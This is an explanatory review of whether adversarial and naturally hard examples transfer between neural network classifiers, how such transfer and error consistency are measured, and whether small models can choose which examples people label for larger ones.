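# Do hard and adversarial examples transfer between neural networks, and can they cut the cost of labels?

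## Hard inputs, adversarial inputs and the cost of labels

Neural networks that sort images, sentences or recordings into categories learn from examples that people have labelled. Raw examples are often plentiful, but labelling them takes time and sometimes expertise. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that one minute of speech can take ten minutes to label word by word, and nearly seven hours to label by individual speech sounds. Marking genes and diseases in biomedical articles often requires biologists with PhD-level training. If some labels help a network more than others, people could label only the most useful examples.

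Finding those examples usually takes a trained network, and large networks take a lot of computation to train. If two networks fail on the same examples, a small network could be used to choose which examples people label for a large one. Lewis and Catlett showed in 1994 that a simple statistical classifier could select training examples for one that needed more computation. *Selection via Proxy* (Coleman, Yeh and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to deep networks, using image networks that train in about 30 minutes to choose data for one that needs four hours. The small networks made more errors but ranked examples in much the same order as the large one. Rankings do not always agree this well. *σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) compared how a small network and one 32 times wider ranked unlabelled digit images. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation)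 was 0.07 under standard settings and 0.75 with a method that keeps uncertainty estimates stable across widths.

### Classifiers and the inputs they get wrong

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network computes its answer in layers of simple arithmetic, and its architecture is the number, width, type and connections of those layers. The network learns from labelled examples, called the training set. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps that lower the loss. Most classifiers produce a probability for every class and predict the most probable one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two most probable classes tie, so a small step across it changes the prediction.

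A hard example is an unaltered input that a trained network gets wrong, learns late or is unsure about. Here, "unsure" means that the network spreads its probability over several classes. These signs of difficulty often occur together, but a network can be wrong with high confidence. One common measure of late learning requires labels because it counts "forgetting events", the times during training that a network misclassifies an example it had earlier classified correctly. For unlabelled data, uncertainty has to stand in for error. Lewis and Gale (1994) made this point in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, noting that without labels, the classifier itself must be used to guess which examples it misclassifies.

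An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it, without changing its true class. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces a well-known case in which a small, calculated change to the pixels of a panda photograph makes a network label it a gibbon with high confidence. Attackers usually calculate such changes from the input gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the input changes. For example, an attacker can use the gradient to find a small adjustment to the pixels of an aeroplane image that raises the probability of "cat", and then apply it.

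Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a formal version. Let f be the classifier and O an ideal labeller who always returns the true class, in practice a person or a panel. Take an input x that the network classifies correctly, so that f(x) = O(x). A changed input x′ is an adversarial example within distance ε if

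- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the change is no larger than ε;
- f(x′) ≠ f(x), meaning that the prediction has changed;
- O(x′) = O(x), meaning that the true class has not.

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, commonly the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical limit for photographs is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Researchers rarely check that a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. They assume that it does if ε is small enough, but this assumption can fail. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network for handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could move its prediction away from the correct digit. They then altered digits by hand within that limit. People read a different digit in 88% of cases, and the network agreed with them on only 12% of the altered images. Anyone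 who perturbs an image and reuses the old label relies on the same assumption. When the perturbation is large, a person has to check the image again, which costs as much as a new label.

### The first report of transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and reported that such examples transfer between networks. For an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network output l while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They could not solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for class l, adjusting the weight until the prediction changed to l. They then tested the images made on one network (the source network) on other networks (the target networks).

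Their detailed figures come from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. One experiment used networks trained on the same data with different settings. Images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two hidden layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Images altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Both networks classified every unaltered training image correctly, and stronger random noise caused no errors in either, so the alterations did affect the network they were not designed to fool.

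Some of the larger error rates in the same experiment are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because the target classifiers also misclassify many unaltered images. A heavily constrained linear classifier, for example, misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial images made using the 100-unit network and 21.2% of the unaltered images.

In the more surprising experiment, Szegedy and colleagues varied the training data. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and perturbed test images. They tested the smallest perturbation that fooled the source network, then the same perturbation enlarged from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1.

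| Source network | Target network | Target's error, smallest perturbation | Target's error, enlarged perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100, second half | 100-100, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
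| 100-100, second half | 123-456, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise of similar size | all three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

(The paired numbers give the units in each network's two hidden layers.)

The smallest perturbations transferred weakly between networks trained on separate halves of the data, causing error rates of 5.1 to 8.2%, compared with a little over 2% for noise. This is partly because the search stops as soon as the image crosses the source network's decision boundary, so a target network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly. Pushing further in the same direction raised the error rate to between 22 and 50%, while noise of that size had almost no effect. Networks with no training images in common were therefore vulnerable, to some degree, to perturbations in the same directions.

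These results came from small networks on an easy task and are now dated. Transfer between modern networks varies widely. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50, a standard image network, to make untargeted perturbations (aimed at any wrong class). With one common method, VGG-16, a network of the same broad family, misclassified 57.9% of the altered photographs, while a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different, misclassified 14.5%. A stronger method raised these figures to 84.6% and 46.3%.

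Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. They compared this to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice in which engineers find the training examples that a model scores badly, give them more weight and train again. Their method brought a small digit network's test error below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with the best alternative they cite for a network of that size. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the inner layers as well as the images. The method needed no new labels, because each altered example kept the label of its original. Choosing which unlabelled examples people should label is a separate task that other research addresses.

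### How a model chooses what people label

Active learning is a procedure in which a model repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. In its most common form it starts from a large unlabelled pool and runs as a loop:

1. People label a small initial set, usually drawn at random.
2. Engineers train a model on the labels collected so far.
3. The model computes a score for every example left in the pool.
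4. People label the batch of examples with the highest scores.
5. The new labels join the training set, and the loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The acquisition model scores examples to determine which ones are labelled. A successor model is a different model trained later on those labelled examples. Results are usually compared with a random baseline, which is the same model trained on an equal number of labelled examples drawn at random.

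Lewis and Gale tested an early version on newswire headlines, with topics that covered between about one headline in 200 and one in 1,500. Random labelling is inefficient for rare topics, since 500 random headlines will usually contain no example of a topic that occurs once in a thousand. Their loop started from three headlines on the topic and requested four labels at a time for 249 rounds. It reached a given quality with up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling. The reduction can be larger for rarer classes and is more modest on a balanced task. Settles trained a simple classifier to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 new labels, its accuracy was 81% with chosen examples and 73% with random ones.

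The simplest score is uncertainty. The least-confidence score is 1 − max P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability the model gives to class y for input x. An image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.1, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.45, so people label it sooner. A common alternative is entropy, −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), which uses the probabilities of all classes. The choice between them may matter little, since Coleman and colleagues found that, for the same trained model, the rankings from such measures had a correlation above 0.96.

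Engineers can also score examples with a committee, by training several models on the same labelled set and sending people the examples on which the models disagree most. This can separate two situations that an uncertainty score can't. If every model gives an ambiguous image the same even odds, uncertainty is at its highest, but the models don't disagree. If half the models are sure of one class and half of another, a label can settle which half is right. Settles reports good results from committees of only two or three models, but each additional deep network takes a lot of computation to train. An alternative that needs only one trained network is to run it several times with random parts switched off and treat the varying outputs as votes.

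Diversity methods choose examples that differ from one another, without using the network's predictions. One of them, greedy k-centers, represents each example by the activity of the network's last hidden layer and repeatedly picks the example farthest from its nearest already chosen neighbour. The selected set therefore covers the pool and avoids near-duplicates. Many recent methods combine approaches. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) describes one that first takes the most uncertain examples and then selects a varied subset of them.

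### Shared failures, shared usefulness and savings

Whether a cheap network can reduce the cost of labels for an expensive one depends on three things: whether the two networks fail on the same inputs, whether both improve when people label the same examples, and whether that improvement costs less than it would with labels for randomly chosen examples. Most of the evidence addresses only one of these, and establishing one does not establish the next.

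Two networks can fail on the same image because its label is wrong or the picture is unreadable, in which case labelling more images like it may help neither. Even labels that clearly help one model may not help another. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, trained a recurrent network (an LSTM, which reads text word by word) to separate subjective from objective sentences. With a tenth of the pool labelled, it reached 84.1% accuracy when trained on examples it had chosen itself, 82.9% on random ones, and 82.7% on examples chosen by either of two other kinds of model. These differences are only about a point on one dataset, but they are enough to show that the benefit can disappear when a different kind of model chooses the examples.

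Conversely, models whose accuracy differs greatly can respond similarly to training data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten bodies of text. Data that lowered the loss of a model with 57 million parameters generally also lowered the loss of one with 760 million, and the correlation remained high on some tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. It was weaker for their smallest models on two question-answering tests. They compared whole sources of text, so their results do not show whether two models benefit from the same individual labels. The results do suggest that a weak model may be more useful for choosing training data than its error rate implies.

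An example that an acquisition model ranks highly may still not be worth paying to label. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on five models that answer questions about images, across four datasets, and found little or no improvement over random selection. Some combinations did worse. The methods kept choosing groups of questions that the models failed to learn even when given the answers, such as questions that require reading a sign in the picture or knowing what a car badge stands for. With such questions removed from the pool, active learning did better than random selection. This is good evidence against using difficulty to judge which examples are worth labelling, since the hardest examples taught the models least.

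Coleman and colleagues mainly report a saving in computing. On one set of product reviews, using a model that needs little computing to choose the examples made selection up to 41.9 times faster without a significant loss of accuracy, but people still had to label as many examples as before. A project that spends most of its money on annotators would gain little from that. A team also can't easily find out in advance whether active learning will reduce its own labelling bill. To compare chosen examples with random ones, it must pay to label a random set too, which, as Lowell and colleagues point out, defeats the purpose of the method.

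## How transfer between networks is measured

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer as the target network's error rate on images altered to fool the source network. Later researchers have used several other definitions, and the choice of definition can change the transfer rate reported for a single experiment by tens of percentage points. This rate covers only altered inputs, so errors on unaltered inputs, difficulty scores and label savings need separate measures.

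### Transfer rates for perturbed inputs

Let s(x) and t(x) be the classes that the source and target networks predict for an input x whose true class is y, and let x′ be the version of x that an attacker perturbed to fool the source. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability:

T = P( t(x′) ≠ y | s(x) = t(x) = y and s(x′) ≠ y )

The vertical bar means "given that", so the rate covers only inputs that both networks classified correctly before the attack and on which the attack fooled the source. Without these conditions, the rate would also depend on the two networks' accuracy and on how well the attack works on the source, so results from different settings would be hard to compare.

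Other researchers measure transfer over a larger set of examples. Wang, Ge and colleagues count the target's errors over all adversarial examples, including any made from images that the target already misclassified. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, whether or not the attack fooled the source. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested five networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, so none of the errors predated the attack. They reported the target's accuracy on the adversarial examples, so a lower number means more transfer.

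Suppose two networks, a source and a target, both classify the same 1,000 images correctly. An attacker perturbs all of them, and 950 of the perturbed images fool the source. Of these 950, 380 also fool the target, and on 95 of those 380 the target gives the same wrong class as the source. The 50 images that don't fool the source don't fool the target either. Random noise of equal size fools the target on 60 of the 1,000 images. To illustrate the widest denominator, suppose the test set also contains 200 images that the target misclassifies both before and after the attack.

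| Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target errors, among images that fool the source | 380 / 950 | 40% |
| Target errors, among images both networks first got right | 380 / 1,000 | 38% |
| Target errors, among all images | 580 / 1,200 | 48% |
| Same wrong class, among images that fool the source | 95 / 950 | 10% |
| Same wrong class, among images both networks first got right | 95 / 1,000 | 9.5% |
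| Target errors beyond those from noise | (380 − 60) / 1,000 | 32% |

The 48% figure is the least informative, because a third of the errors in it were not caused by the attack. The 40% and 38% figures are close here, but the two measures can differ widely when the attack is weak. If an attack fooled the source on only 100 images and 60 of those fooled the target, the conditional rate, which counts only those 100 images, would be 60%, while the rate over all 1,000 images would be 6%. The 100 images may also be unusually easy to make any network misclassify. The conditional rate is better for studying what two networks have in common, and the rate over all images for estimating how much damage an attacker could do.

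**Targeted and untargeted success.** An untargeted transfer rate counts any wrong answer from the target network, while a targeted rate counts only answers that match the class the attacker chose. If the attacker in the example had aimed each perturbation at a chosen class, and the source had predicted that class on all 950 images, the targeted transfer rate would be 10%. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports both rates, each as a share of the examples that succeed on the source. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), many studies report only untargeted transfer and never check which wrong class the target predicts.

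A low targeted rate can be better evidence of a shared weakness than a high untargeted one. If a target network with 1,000 classes made errors at random, about one error in a thousand would match the chosen class. But real errors are not random, because most networks that misclassify a husky label it as another breed of dog. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a wrong class for each photograph that was far in meaning from the true one.

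A large perturbation may spoil an image for any network, whether or not the networks share a weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, showed that the results of the usual test depend heavily on the size of the perturbations and on whether they are targeted, meaning designed to produce a chosen wrong label. They made perturbations on ResNet-50 for 500 images that every network in the comparison classified correctly. With untargeted perturbations of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the best of seven attacks fooled three other networks 71.9% of the time on average. That average fell to 14.3% with a limit of 4, to 11.7% with targeted perturbations at the original limit, and to 0.3% with both restrictions. The attack still succeeded on ResNet-50 at least 95% of the time in all three stricter tests.

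They reasonably conclude that the usual test can overstate genuine transfer, but the drop from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't show how much of the original figure came from spoiled images, because a smaller perturbation may also fail to cross the target's decision boundary, as in the first transfer experiments. Perturbation size alone had little effect in their own data, where a plain gradient attack with the same limit of 16 fooled the three targets only 6.2% of the time. The choice of source network mattered much more. When they ran the plain attack on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, the images fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time.

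Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation gives a more direct estimate of how many errors come from the perturbation's size alone. In the worked example, noise accounts for 6 of the 38 percentage points. It can account for far more when the target is a poor classifier. The heavily constrained linear classifier tested by Szegedy and colleagues misclassified nearly as many images with random noise (18.3%) as adversarial images, although the noise was somewhat stronger than the adversarial perturbation.

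The attack and the random noise used as a control must be equal in size by the same measure of distance. If the attack may change each pixel by up to 16, the control should move every pixel up or down by the full 16 at random. Noise drawn evenly from −16 to 16 changes pixels by only about 8 on average, which makes the attack look better than it is. Even well-matched noise has no structure, so it can't show whether an attack blurs edges or adds texture in a way that would harm any network. A perturbation calculated for a different image would be a stricter control.

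**Differences in robustness.** Some targets resist every attack, even those made directly on them. To allow for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack made directly on the target. This normalised rate can mislead in comparisons between attacks. Between two vision transformers they tested, both trained to resist attacks, the plain gradient attack transferred 13.6% of the time and the more elaborate one 13.8%. Direct attacks on the target succeeded 42.0% and 17.4% of the time, so the normalised rates are 0.32 and 0.79. The elaborate attack looks more than twice as transferable only because it succeeds less often when made directly on the target.

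Two practical details also affect the results. Some researchers test perturbed images as unrounded numbers, although a real attacker usually has to save an image file, which rounds every pixel. Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore recommend saving the images before testing them. They also found that newer published ResNet weights are more robust than the old ones, so the same target name in two papers may refer to different networks.

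### Shared errors on unaltered inputs

Natural errors are compared between two networks that classify the same inputs, with neither network acting as source or target. The simplest measure is the joint error rate, the share of inputs that both get wrong. If network A errs on 100 of 1,000 inputs, network B errs on 80, and both err on 48, the joint error rate is 4.8%. B shares 48% of A's errors, and A shares 60% of B's. These figures need to be compared with chance. If the errors were independent, the networks would share 0.10 × 0.08 × 1,000 = 8 errors, so they share six times as many as chance predicts.

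Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that corrects for chance, which they call error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. If p_A and p_B are the two accuracies, then

- observed agreement: p_obs = (inputs both get right + inputs both get wrong) / all inputs
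- agreement expected by chance: p_exp = p_A · p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)
- error consistency: κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

A kappa of 1 means that the networks err on exactly the same inputs, 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would predict, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that. In the example, both networks are right on 1,000 − 100 − 80 + 48 = 868 inputs. Observed agreement is (868 + 48) / 1,000 = 0.916. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.836. Kappa is 0.080 / 0.164, or about 0.49.

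Kappa could not have reached 1 for these two networks, because A makes more errors than B. At most, they could share all 80 of B's errors, which would raise observed agreement to 0.98 and kappa to about 0.88. Dividing the actual kappa by this maximum gives 0.49 / 0.88, or about 0.56. This equals (48 − 8) / (80 − 8), the excess of shared errors over chance as a share of the largest possible excess. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that researchers have often compared classifiers with very different accuracies, for which kappa has to be low. In the extreme case, if one network makes no errors, kappa is 0 however well the other does.

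Klein and colleagues also give a more intuitive interpretation of kappa, in which one network copies the other's result (right or wrong) on some share of inputs and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two networks are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. Otherwise, the share needed for a given kappa depends on which network does the copying. In the example, kappa would be the same if B copied A on 44% of inputs or A copied B on 54%.

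Kappa is also noisy because it depends heavily on a small number of errors. To estimate the uncertainty, Klein and colleagues repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the tested inputs, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa each time. They then report the range of the middle 95% of values. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, this range was about 0.2 wide even with 400 inputs, and wider for networks that were almost always right or almost always wrong. For the 1,000 inputs in the example, a standard approximation gives a range from about 0.39 to 0.58. A difference of 0.05 between two pairs of networks would mean very little on a test of this size.

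A high kappa does not show that two networks work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to sorting algorithms, which can produce identical lists by different steps. Kappa also counts two networks as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a toaster. Wrong labels can also raise kappa sharply. If 20 of the 48 shared errors were correct answers to mislabelled images, removing those images, which make up only 2% of the test set, would lower kappa from 0.49 to 0.35.

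### Agreement between difficulty scores

Error consistency treats each answer as simply right or wrong. A difficulty score gives finer information, because it also separates examples that a network barely gets right from those it finds easy. To compare the scores from two networks, researchers usually rank the examples by each score and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

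where n is the number of examples and d is the difference between an example's two ranks. Because only the order counts, one network can find every example harder than the other does and the correlation can still be 1.

A correlation between two architectures' scores is hard to interpret without knowing how well the scores from separate runs of one architecture correlate. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same architecture on the same data give different scores. If two such runs correlate at 0.80, a correlation of 0.75 with another architecture is nearly as high as anyone could expect. If they correlate at 0.98, the same 0.75 reflects a real difference between the architectures.

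A standard correction for noise, from psychological testing, divides the correlation between two architectures by the geometric mean of their repeat-run correlations. For example, if repeat runs correlate at 0.80 for architecture A and 0.90 for B, and A correlates with B at 0.70, the corrected value is 0.70 / √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.82. The correction is only approximate for ranks, and it assumes that the random variation in the two scores is unrelated. Averaging each architecture's scores over several runs before comparing them also removes some of the noise. Kappa and transfer rates vary with the random start too, so repeat runs are just as useful a reference for them.

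A correlation over a whole dataset can also hide disagreement about the hardest examples, since two networks may agree on thousands of easy ones but not on which few hundred are hardest. This matters because active learning uses only the top of the ranking. A more direct test is to count the examples that both networks pick. If each picks 500 from a pool of 10,000, they will have about 25 in common by chance alone.

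### Gains from chosen labels

To test whether choosing which examples to label helps, researchers usually take a dataset that already has labels, hide them, and reveal only the labels of the examples the method selects. After each round, they train the model, test it, and plot its accuracy against the number of labels revealed, which gives a learning curve. Randomly selected examples give a second curve for comparison. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, reviewed 306 papers from 2017 to 2024 that tested methods of choosing examples, and found that 65 did not compare the method with random selection.

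There are three common ways to compare the curves:

- **The gap at a fixed budget** is the accuracy with chosen labels minus the accuracy with the same number of random ones. It suits a team that knows how many labels it can afford.
- **The area between the curves** adds up the gaps over all budgets tested. Dividing it by the range of budgets gives the average gap.
- **Labels to a set accuracy** compares how many labels each method needs to reach, say, 80%. This is the closest to a saving in money, but only 26 of the 306 papers stopped at a set accuracy and compared the number of labels.

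All three depend on where the experiment stops. The two curves start together because both methods begin with the same labelled set, and they meet again once people have labelled the whole pool. Any gap between them must therefore shrink eventually, and continuing the experiment after that lowers the average gap.

Kath and colleagues propose the speed-up factor to reduce this dependence. They fit both learning curves with a function of the same shape, such as

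accuracy(x) = a · (1 − e^(c − x/b))

where x is the number of labels added after the initial set. The values of a and c are the same for both methods and fix the final and starting accuracy. Only b differs, and it determines how many labels the curve needs to rise. The speed-up factor is

S = b_chosen / b_random

This is the number of chosen labels needed to match a given number of random ones, divided by that number of random ones. Despite the name, a lower value is better. A value of 0.25 means a quarter as many labels as random selection, and 1.1 means 10% more. The table applies each measure to their illustrative pair of curves, with a = 0.9, c = −0.2, and b equal to 150 for chosen labels and 600 for random ones.

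| Labels added | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, chosen | Gap | Average gap so far | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45% | 80% | 35 points | 26 points | 0.25 |
| 1,200 | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 23 points | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 89.5% | 90.0% | 0.5 points | 11 points | 0.25 |

The same method could be reported as a gain of 35 points or half a point. Counting the labels needed to reach a set accuracy would give a consistent answer on these smooth curves, since reaching 80% takes 300 chosen labels or 1,200 random ones. On real curves, this count becomes unreliable near the plateau. An experimenter who measured the random baseline's accuracy just 0.3 points too low would conclude that it needs about 550 more labels to reach 89.5% than it really does.

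The speed-up factor is constant in the table because the curve-fitting method assumes that chosen labels are worth the same multiple of random ones at every accuracy. In tests on four datasets with seven selection methods (one of them random), Kath and colleagues found this roughly true through the middle of the curves, and the factor changed less with the stopping point than the alternatives did. But a single number would be misleading for a method that helps early and does harm later. They advise against using the factor when accuracy rises and falls a lot, or when the model has made less than about 20 to 30% of its possible improvement. The factor also leaves out the cost of computing. Comparisons between selection methods are valid only for the same dataset, model and training procedure.

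None of these measures shows how much of the benefit survives when one model chooses the labels and another learns from them. Retained gain does. For a successor model at a fixed budget,

R = (accuracy on the acquisition model's choices − accuracy on random examples) / (accuracy on its own choices − accuracy on random examples)

A value of 1 means that the successor gains as much from the other model's choices as from its own, and 0 means that it gains nothing over random examples. The value is negative if the other model's choices are worse than random ones, and above 1 if they are better than the successor's own. In Lowell, Lipton and Wallace's experiment on subjective and objective sentences, the LSTM scored 1.2 points higher with its own choices than with random examples, and 0.2 points lower with another model's choices than with random examples, so its retained gain is −0.2 / 1.2, or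 about −17%.

A small error in the random baseline can change that percentage a lot. If the true baseline were half a point lower, the retained gain would be 0.3 / 1.7, or about +18%. The ratio becomes very unstable when the successor gains little from its own choices, and it has no useful meaning when that gain is zero or negative. A retained gain is therefore worth reporting only with the two accuracy differences used to calculate it, averaged over several training runs.

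Retained gain in accuracy also changes with the label budget, as does any gap measured at a fixed budget. Comparing the shares of labels saved partly avoids this. For example, if the successor has a speed-up factor of 0.5 with its own choices and 0.8 with another model's, it saves 50% of the labels in the first case and 20% in the second, so it keeps 40% of the saving when it uses the other model's choices.

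## Theories of why two networks fail on the same inputs

A transfer rate measures how often two networks fail on the same inputs, but it doesn't explain why they do. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: the networks respond to the same directions of change in the input, they rely on the same fragile patterns in the data, they compress information in similar ways, or they compute nearly the same function with different internal workings. Almost all of this work is about adversarial examples, so the explanations may not apply to naturally hard inputs.

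### Aligned input gradients

The oldest of these explanations starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to ε. To change the score most, the attacker moves each value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the score changes by εmn. A typical input photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all of similar size, the attacker's change moves the score about 390 times (√n) as far as a typical random one.

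Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of a linear model's weights. A single step along the signs of that gradient, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, made one deep digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

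The same reasoning gives a formula for transfer, which Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived. Let g_s and g_t be the input gradients of the source's loss and the target's loss at the same image. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by approximately δ · g_t, if we ignore curvature. An attacker who can see only the source, and can move the image a total distance of ε, moves it along the source's gradient:

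δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖

The rise in the target's loss is then

δ · g_t = ε · (g_s · g_t) / ‖g_s‖ = ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the source's gradient cancels out. What remains is the size of the perturbation, the size of the target's gradient (how sensitive the target is to any change) and the cosine (how well the two gradients line up).

An attack made directly on the target would raise its loss by ε‖g_t‖, and the cosine is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves. If a direct attack raises the loss by 3 and the cosine is 0.2, the transferred attack raises it by 0.6, and the attacker needs a perturbation five times as large to raise it by 3. This fits the first transfer experiments, in which larger perturbations transferred far more often. A cosine of 0.2 is still much larger than that of two random directions in 150,528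 dimensions, which is typically about 0.003.

The formula doesn't explain why the gradients of separately trained networks point in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that all networks trained on a task resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and that this classifier is similar when trained on different subsets of the data. If so, a perturbation should push different networks towards the same wrong class. They tested this by making adversarial examples on a deep network and running them through two shallow ones: a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to stored patterns and so behaves much less linearly. When both the deep network and the shallow one were wrong, the linear classifier predicted the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the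 time.

The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence for linearity. The RBF network also matched the linear classifier's wrong class 53.6% of the time, which could mean that some digits look like particular other digits. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

Many networks are made of a huge number of linear pieces, each covering a small region of possible inputs. If networks were as linear as the original argument requires, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this more directly and reports that they lie in different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction does. This rules out the strict version of the linearity premise, but the transfer formula could still be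 a good approximation if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on several kinds of classifier that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images and made a simpler and a more complex version of each classifier. The better the source's and target's gradients lined up, the closer the transferred attack came to the error rate of a direct attack. Simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool than complex ones of the same kind, but simpler sources produced perturbations that transferred better. Demontis and colleagues attribute the advantage of simpler sources to a third factor, the variability of the source's loss. A complex model's loss changes a lot with the training sample, so an attack may climb to a local peak that doesn't exist in the target's loss. The main results also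 held for classifiers of Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

The formula doesn't cover random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no input gradient, but in their experiments perturbations made on other classifiers often fooled these forests on the digit task. In one tree, the choice between 8 and 9 depended on whether a single pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack happened to raise it from 0 to 0.028. Some transfer therefore happens because small changes in almost any direction can fool the target, so the attack doesn't need much alignment.

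### Shared patterns that are predictive but fragile

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks fail on the same inputs because their training data contain patterns that predict the correct label but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. Suppose photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture that people can't see. Training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, so the network will learn this texture along with ears and whiskers. A second network trained on similar photographs will probably learn it too. If an attacker adds the texture to a photograph of a dog, both networks may classify it as a cat.

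They define these patterns formally for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. It is

- useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is clearly above zero, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label;
- robustly useful if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each input.

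A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Their best-known experiment tests whether perturbations really contain patterns of this kind:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training image, pick a class and perturb the image slightly so that the network predicts that class, for example turning a "dog" into a "cat".
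3. Change the label to match, so that people see an ordinary dog with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should do no better than the 10% accuracy of guessing. When Ilyas and colleagues picked the new classes at random, it reached 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. When they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat, it reached 43.7%.

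The fixed rule is the better test, although it gives lower accuracy. With random classes, the perturbation may slightly strengthen visible patterns that belong to the new class, and Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) found that a network can get a small part of its accuracy from these patterns. Under the fixed rule, a network that relied on visible patterns would learn that dog shapes mean "cat" and misclassify the dogs in the test set, so any success must come from something else in the images.

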